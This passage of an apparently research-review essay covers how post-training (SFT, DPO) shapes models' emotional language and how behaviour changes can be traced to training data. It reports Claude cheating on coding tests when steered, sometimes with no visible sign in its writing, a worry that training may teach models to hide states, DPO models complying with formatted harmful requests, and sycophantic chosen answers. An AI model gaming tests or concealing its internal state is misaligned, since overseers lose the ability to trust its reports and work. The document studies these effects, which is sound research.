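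The logit measure is also close to what the training targeted. DPO made Gemma less likely to write frustrated text, and the measure tracks how strongly each layer favours emotional words. It would miss a state that affects behaviour without favouring those words. Hollowell's work on Gemma 2 shows that word scores can miss emotional structure. Throughout the first half of the layers in the 27B models, converting an emotion vector into word scores generally failed to pick out the emotion's own name, even though other measurements found emotional structure there. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions would be hard to detect reliably, because researchers can only check a measure against the emotion in the text.

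An experiment on Claude shows that its internal emotion can differ from the emotion visible in its writing. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks with tests it could pass only by cheating, and added or subtracted emotion vectors while it worked. Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the "desperate" vector was strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time when it was strongly added. In one example with "desperate" added, Claude cheated with no clear sign of desperation in its writing. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but it left visible signs in the writing, such as outbursts in capital letters.

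Sofroniew and colleagues therefore worry that punishing a model for displaying negative emotions could teach it to conceal them, and that this concealment could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. Soligo and colleagues have the same concern, especially about training on a model's written reasoning, where people might notice a problem from signs of distress. But the Claude experiment created the mismatch by adding a vector from outside, so it shows that a hidden state could influence behaviour without showing that training a model to be calmer produces such a state.

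In Gemma's case, training seems more likely to have partly removed the distress than to have concealed it. The middle layers matter most, the internal scores fell along with the expressed frustration, and the original Gemma's outbursts were often so incoherent that it seems unlikely the model was carefully managing its tone. But the retrained model could still produce distress, since it often continued an outburst that had already started. DPO may have made the distressed state harder to enter while leaving the state itself largely intact.

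A better test would look for effects of distress that don't depend on emotional words. Researchers could extract emotion vectors from the original Gemma, measure them in the original and retrained models during the same rejections, and count how often each model cheats or gives up on an impossible task. If the retrained model wrote calmly but its "desperate" readings and its cheating stayed at the original model's level, the training would have hidden the problem. If both fell, there would be much less reason to suspect a hidden state. Taking the same readings at OLMo's SFT and DPO checkpoints would show whether ordinary post-training, which doesn't single out emotional language, makes what a model writes diverge from what it represents.

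## Tracing a stage's effect to its training examples

If a model's tone changes during DPO, a developer who wants to undo the change has to find which of several hundred thousand preference pairs caused it. This search is called *training data attribution*. Because Ai2 publishes its data and the checkpoint before each stage, researchers can test suspected examples by removing them, repeating the stage, and checking whether the change still appears.

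Removing examples tests whether they were necessary for the change, and adding them to a dataset that lacks them tests whether they are sufficient. Examples can be sufficient without being necessary, because a model may be able to learn the same habit from many different examples.

### Matching a change in behaviour to preference pairs

The clearest success so far comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal activations, and its researchers looked at compliance with harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B, not at emotional language. After DPO, the model carried out some harmful requests that it had refused after SFT, but only when the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers traced this to preference pairs as follows:

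1. They had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests, and added formatting instructions. They kept the 150 requests that drew a harmful answer only from the DPO model, and only with the formatting instruction.
2. For each of these, they ran both models' answers through the SFT model and averaged its activations over each answer. They subtracted the average for the SFT answer from the average for the DPO answer.
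3. They averaged the 150 differences into one direction, the *probe*.
4. For every preference pair, they calculated the same kind of difference between the chosen and the rejected answer.
5. They ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed in the probe's direction.
6. They removed the top 30,000 of about 378,000 pairs, or swapped their chosen and rejected labels, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

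In symbols, if h(y) is the SFT model's average activation on answer y,

probe = average of [h(DPO answer) − h(SFT answer)]

score of a pair = cosine of the angle between the probe and [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-scoring pairs had the opposite preference, so the dataset trained the model both to comply with such requests and to refuse them.

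The researchers tested the retrained models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from real chatbot logs, collecting 100 answers to each. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping their labels reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in maths performance. Removal is the cleaner test of cause because swapping also adds thousands of examples that train the model to refuse. Those examples could reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs had not caused them.

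The preference answers came from 20 models, and removing every pair with an answer from any of four of these models gave the largest reduction, 84%. This result is less specific, because those pairs differ from the rest in many ways and each ranking method picked a different set of four models.

When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, ranking pairs with the probe worked better than two other methods. One used GPT-5-mini to score how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one, and the other estimated each pair's influence from the weight update it would cause. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the weight-update method and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 requests, which, by the researchers' description, involved scoring 3.2 million answers.

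Ariel and Laban measured a drop, between the same two checkpoints, in answers that offer comfort in place of practical help. A researcher could trace this drop with the same method, building the probe from the messages where only the SFT answer failed and then checking which preference pairs match it.

If the DPO answers are longer as well as more practical, such a probe could easily pick up length, and the top pairs may just be those with a longer chosen answer. When Goodfire compared ordinary prompts with preference pairs, some of the matches reflected length or formatting, and one group reflected wordier greetings. Building the probe from answers of similar length would reduce this problem.

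### Predicting the change before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training, what a model would learn from the preference data for OLMo 3 Instruct. Goodfire calls this approach *predictive data debugging*.

The method relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations down into many *features*, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or bold text. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. They counted a feature as present in an answer if it was active on more than 1% of the tokens. For each preference pair, a feature scores +1 if it is present only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is present only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score is the average of its features' scores. For example, a cluster of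 four features, with two present only in the chosen answer, one only in the rejected answer and one in both, would score (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25.

A cluster that usually scores above zero should become more active after DPO. To check this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on OLMo 3's SFT data and then on its preference data. They had the model answer prompts from the preference dataset before and after the preference training, and measured how much each cluster's activity changed. The predicted and actual changes had an R² of 0.9.

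The test behind this figure shows that the clusters favoured by the chosen answers are mostly the ones that grow, in one Llama model, on the kind of prompts it was trained on. Bhalla and colleagues describe the result as a correlation, so it doesn't show that the predicted changes were the right size. It also doesn't show how often a model will use a particular phrase. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary for general readers, makes a broader claim from the same figure, that one can accurately predict which behaviours training will amplify or suppress.

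Predictions of changes for particular kinds of prompt had an R² of only 0.58. Each kind often made up only around 0.1% of the data, so its effects were harder to predict. The 0.58 figure is probably the better guide to how well changes in emotional language can be predicted, because sympathy mostly belongs in replies to people who are upset.

### Emotional tone in the preference data

Among the clusters that Bhalla and colleagues discuss, the closest example to empathy or warmth involves confused or pseudo-profound physics questions, for which the chosen answers often flatter the user. When one user complains that nobody will explain what a photon is, the chosen answer begins by saying that the user is "absolutely right to be frustrated" and that the concern is "profoundly valid", while the rejected answer goes straight to a definition. Bhalla and colleagues also mention clusters for an "assistant-y"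 tone, but they discuss none that is specifically about empathy or warmth.

After DPO, the model's praise for users on such questions, a form of user-directed empathy, rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a 7-point scale, although scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed. An empathy test that used only messages about grief or job loss could miss a similar change.

Goodfire also has an online viewer for the preference data. It shows whether a selected cluster of features is more active in the chosen or the rejected answers, with a 95% confidence interval, and whether the difference has the same direction in both halves of the dataset. Looking for clusters related to sympathy, apology or reassurance would be an easy first step, though it would give only a prediction.

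Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately trained Llama to adopt an emotional tone. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to be relentlessly upbeat, and for about 5% of the preference prompts they created pairs with a cheerful chosen answer and a neutral rejected one. These changes were enough to make Llama more cheerful on ordinary prompts. They had to change the SFT data too, because teaching traits like this through DPO alone required settings that damaged the model's abilities. This fits DPO's weakness at teaching kinds of answers that the model rarely gives.

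### Filtering preference data doesn't always work

The 5% of cheerful examples were enough to change the tone. Bhalla and colleagues got mixed results when they tested removing examples. The table shows harmful answers for three models and two narrower habits for Llama: inventing web links on sensitive topics and writing an odd genre of crude fan fiction.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | DPO on filtered data | Pairs removed |
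|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 5% |
| Harmful answers, OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 5% |
| Harmful answers, OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 3.75% |
| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 0.1% |

The researchers removed the pairs where the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. This reversed DPO's entire effect on harmful answers, and more than reversed it in the OLMo models. They also removed 9,732 pairs in which the chosen answer contained a link, but this undid only about 15% of the increase in invented links. The model must have learned most of this habit from something else, perhaps a general preference for answers that look thorough and authoritative.

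The fan-fiction filter removed pairs containing certain keywords and had almost no effect. Bhalla and colleagues found many more examples of the genre in the SFT data and suggest that DPO amplified a habit the model already had. Similarly, if a model learned a sympathetic phrase during SFT and DPO made its answers more sympathetic in general, deleting the phrase from the preference pairs might change very little.

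### Removing demonstrations

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee reported a similar experiment on SFT data, in which most of the filtering failed. To make repeated retraining practical, they trained a small adapter on OLMo 3 7B's midtrained base model. They used about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the Think model's SFT data.

They studied seven behaviours that were more common after SFT:

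- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each behaviour on its own 100-question test. Rosser and Lee ranked the training documents in four ways: with a classifier trained on activations, a judge model, a version of Goodfire's activation method, and a method based on weight updates. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the adapter, and compared the result with the result of removing the same number of documents at random.

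For most behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal, particularly at 10%. Most surprisingly, the model validated users' feelings ("Your feelings are valid") as much as before after Rosser and Lee removed about 2,500 documents, even though only about 50 documents, fewer than 0.2% of the total, contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern".

Refusal was the exception. The activation classifier and the judge model were best at finding the relevant documents, and when Rosser and Lee added top-ranked refusal documents to a dataset of only coding problems, refusals came back. The classifier also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the model retrained for that test had barely become an assistant and scored like the base model on everything else.

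### Did the filters remove the right documents?

Rosser and Lee don't report how many of the roughly 50 documents they removed. Their judge model might have missed many of them, because they told it to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference and hedging. A simple text search would have found them all. Without a comparison to such a search, the result shows that these attribution methods failed, but it doesn't rule out that the 50 documents had an effect.

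The experiment on bold text doesn't have this problem. Rosser and Lee deleted all double asterisks, which mark bold text, from the training data. The share of answers with bold text didn't fall, so the model didn't need bold text in its SFT examples to keep using it.

They also tested their methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice causes a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest.

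| Documents removed | Share of risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Weight-update method | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Activation classifier | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0.0% |

So the methods can work, but this test is much easier than the real task because half of the documents were harmful and they all came from one source. Success on it doesn't show that a method can find 50 comforting documents among 25,000.

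### Assistant habits from coding problems

Another explanation for the failures, from Rosser and Lee, is that the model could learn the behaviours from almost any SFT data. When they trained the base model on only coding problems, or only reasoning and science problems, most of the seven behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Validating feelings also appeared, though less strongly than after training on the full mixture. Refusal did not increase.

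Coding problems contain very little comforting language for a model to imitate. Rosser and Lee suggest that the base model already had an assistant character with these habits, and that SFT on almost any kind of answer made the model adopt it more consistently. This is plausible for OLMo 3, because its midtraining data included the Tülu 3 data from which Ai2 developed much of the model's SFT mixture. Removing a phrase from the SFT data therefore doesn't remove what the model learned from that phrase earlier in training.

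Their other tests suggest that this is only part of the explanation for validating feelings. When they started the base model's answer with "Okay", it behaved more like the SFT model. The difference disappeared for some habits, but a clear gap remained for validating feelings. In another test, they cut off the finished Think model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the base model continue them. From this they concluded that SFT had taught the model to validate feelings and to refuse, while most of the other habits were already in the base model.

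They also repeated the filtering on a model without midtraining. Removal worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings at 10%, as expected if the habit came from midtraining. But the retrained models that scored lower on these behaviours were often worse assistants too, so some of the drop may have come from a general failure to reply properly.

The small scale of the training is another reason for caution. Only 49% of the adapter model's answers were usable as assistant replies, compared with 98% for Ai2's SFT model. A small adapter trained on 1% of the data may mostly bring out existing habits, while full training on more than two million examples could teach new ones that depend more on particular documents.

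### Are preference pairs easier to trace?

Activation methods are likely to work better on preference pairs than on demonstrations. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so subtracting one answer's activations from the other's removes much of the topic and leaves the difference that DPO acts on. A demonstration has no second answer to subtract, so its activations reflect subject, format, length and tone all at once, and a single comforting sentence may hardly affect their average.

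DPO also starts from a working assistant, so its effects can be fairly specific. SFT, by contrast, changes hundreds of habits at once because it turns a base model into an assistant. If any of 25,000 documents can contribute to that change, it does not depend on any small group of them.

However, the successful and unsuccessful experiments also studied different behaviours. Goodfire's success with preference pairs involved refusal, which was also the only behaviour Rosser and Lee could filter out of the SFT data. The prediction method in the OLMo 3 values study also seems to have mostly detected changes in refusal. The filter for invented links largely failed even though it used preference pairs. Refusals may be easy to trace because they look alike and differ sharply from other answers. A fair comparison of the two stages would trace the same emotional habit through both.

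### A design for tracing one phrase

A researcher who wants to know where a model learned to say "your feelings are valid" could study OLMo 2 1B, if it uses the phrase often enough. It is a practical choice because Banaei and colleagues have already rerun its midtraining and post-training.

The first step is to find the stage responsible for the phrase. The researcher would give every checkpoint several hundred messages from upset users and as many ordinary requests, and collect perhaps 20 answers to each. A text search would count the phrase and its close variants only in actual replies. The researcher would then search the midtraining data, the demonstrations, and the chosen and rejected answers separately. For DPO, the most important pairs are those where only one answer contains the phrase.

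If the phrase becomes common at SFT, the next step is to repeat SFT from the same base model on several versions of the data:

| Version of the data | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, with several seeds | How much does the rate vary by chance? |
| All examples with the phrase removed | Are these examples necessary? |
| As many other replies to upset users removed | Would removing any comforting replies have the same effect? |
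| Phrase deleted, rest of each answer kept | Does the wording matter, or the sympathetic answer around it? |
| Top-ranked examples without the phrase removed | Does the model learn the phrase indirectly? |
| Only maths and code | Does the phrase appear without any comforting examples? |
| Maths and code plus the examples with the phrase | Are these examples sufficient? |

If the phrase becomes common at DPO instead, the researcher could use the same versions with preference pairs, starting from the SFT checkpoint. They could also swap the labels on pairs where only the chosen answer contains the phrase.

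The design also needs a planted phrase, to show that it could detect an effect of the expected size. The researcher would add an unusual sentence of comfort, such as "that's a lot for one pair of shoulders", to as many answers as contain the real phrase, "your feelings are valid". If the model doesn't learn the planted phrase, examples this rare may be too few to teach a phrase at this stage, and the real one probably has another source. Suppose instead that the model learns the planted phrase and stops using it when those examples are removed, but keeps using the real phrase after its examples are removed. The real phrase then probably comes from earlier training, and the researcher would remove it from the midtraining data and run the later stages again.

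Researchers should also check what share of each retrained model's replies are usable, and have people or a judge model rate how comforting the replies are overall. If "it makes sense that you feel this way" replaces "your feelings are valid", the examples controlled the wording, but the habit of comforting people came from somewhere else.
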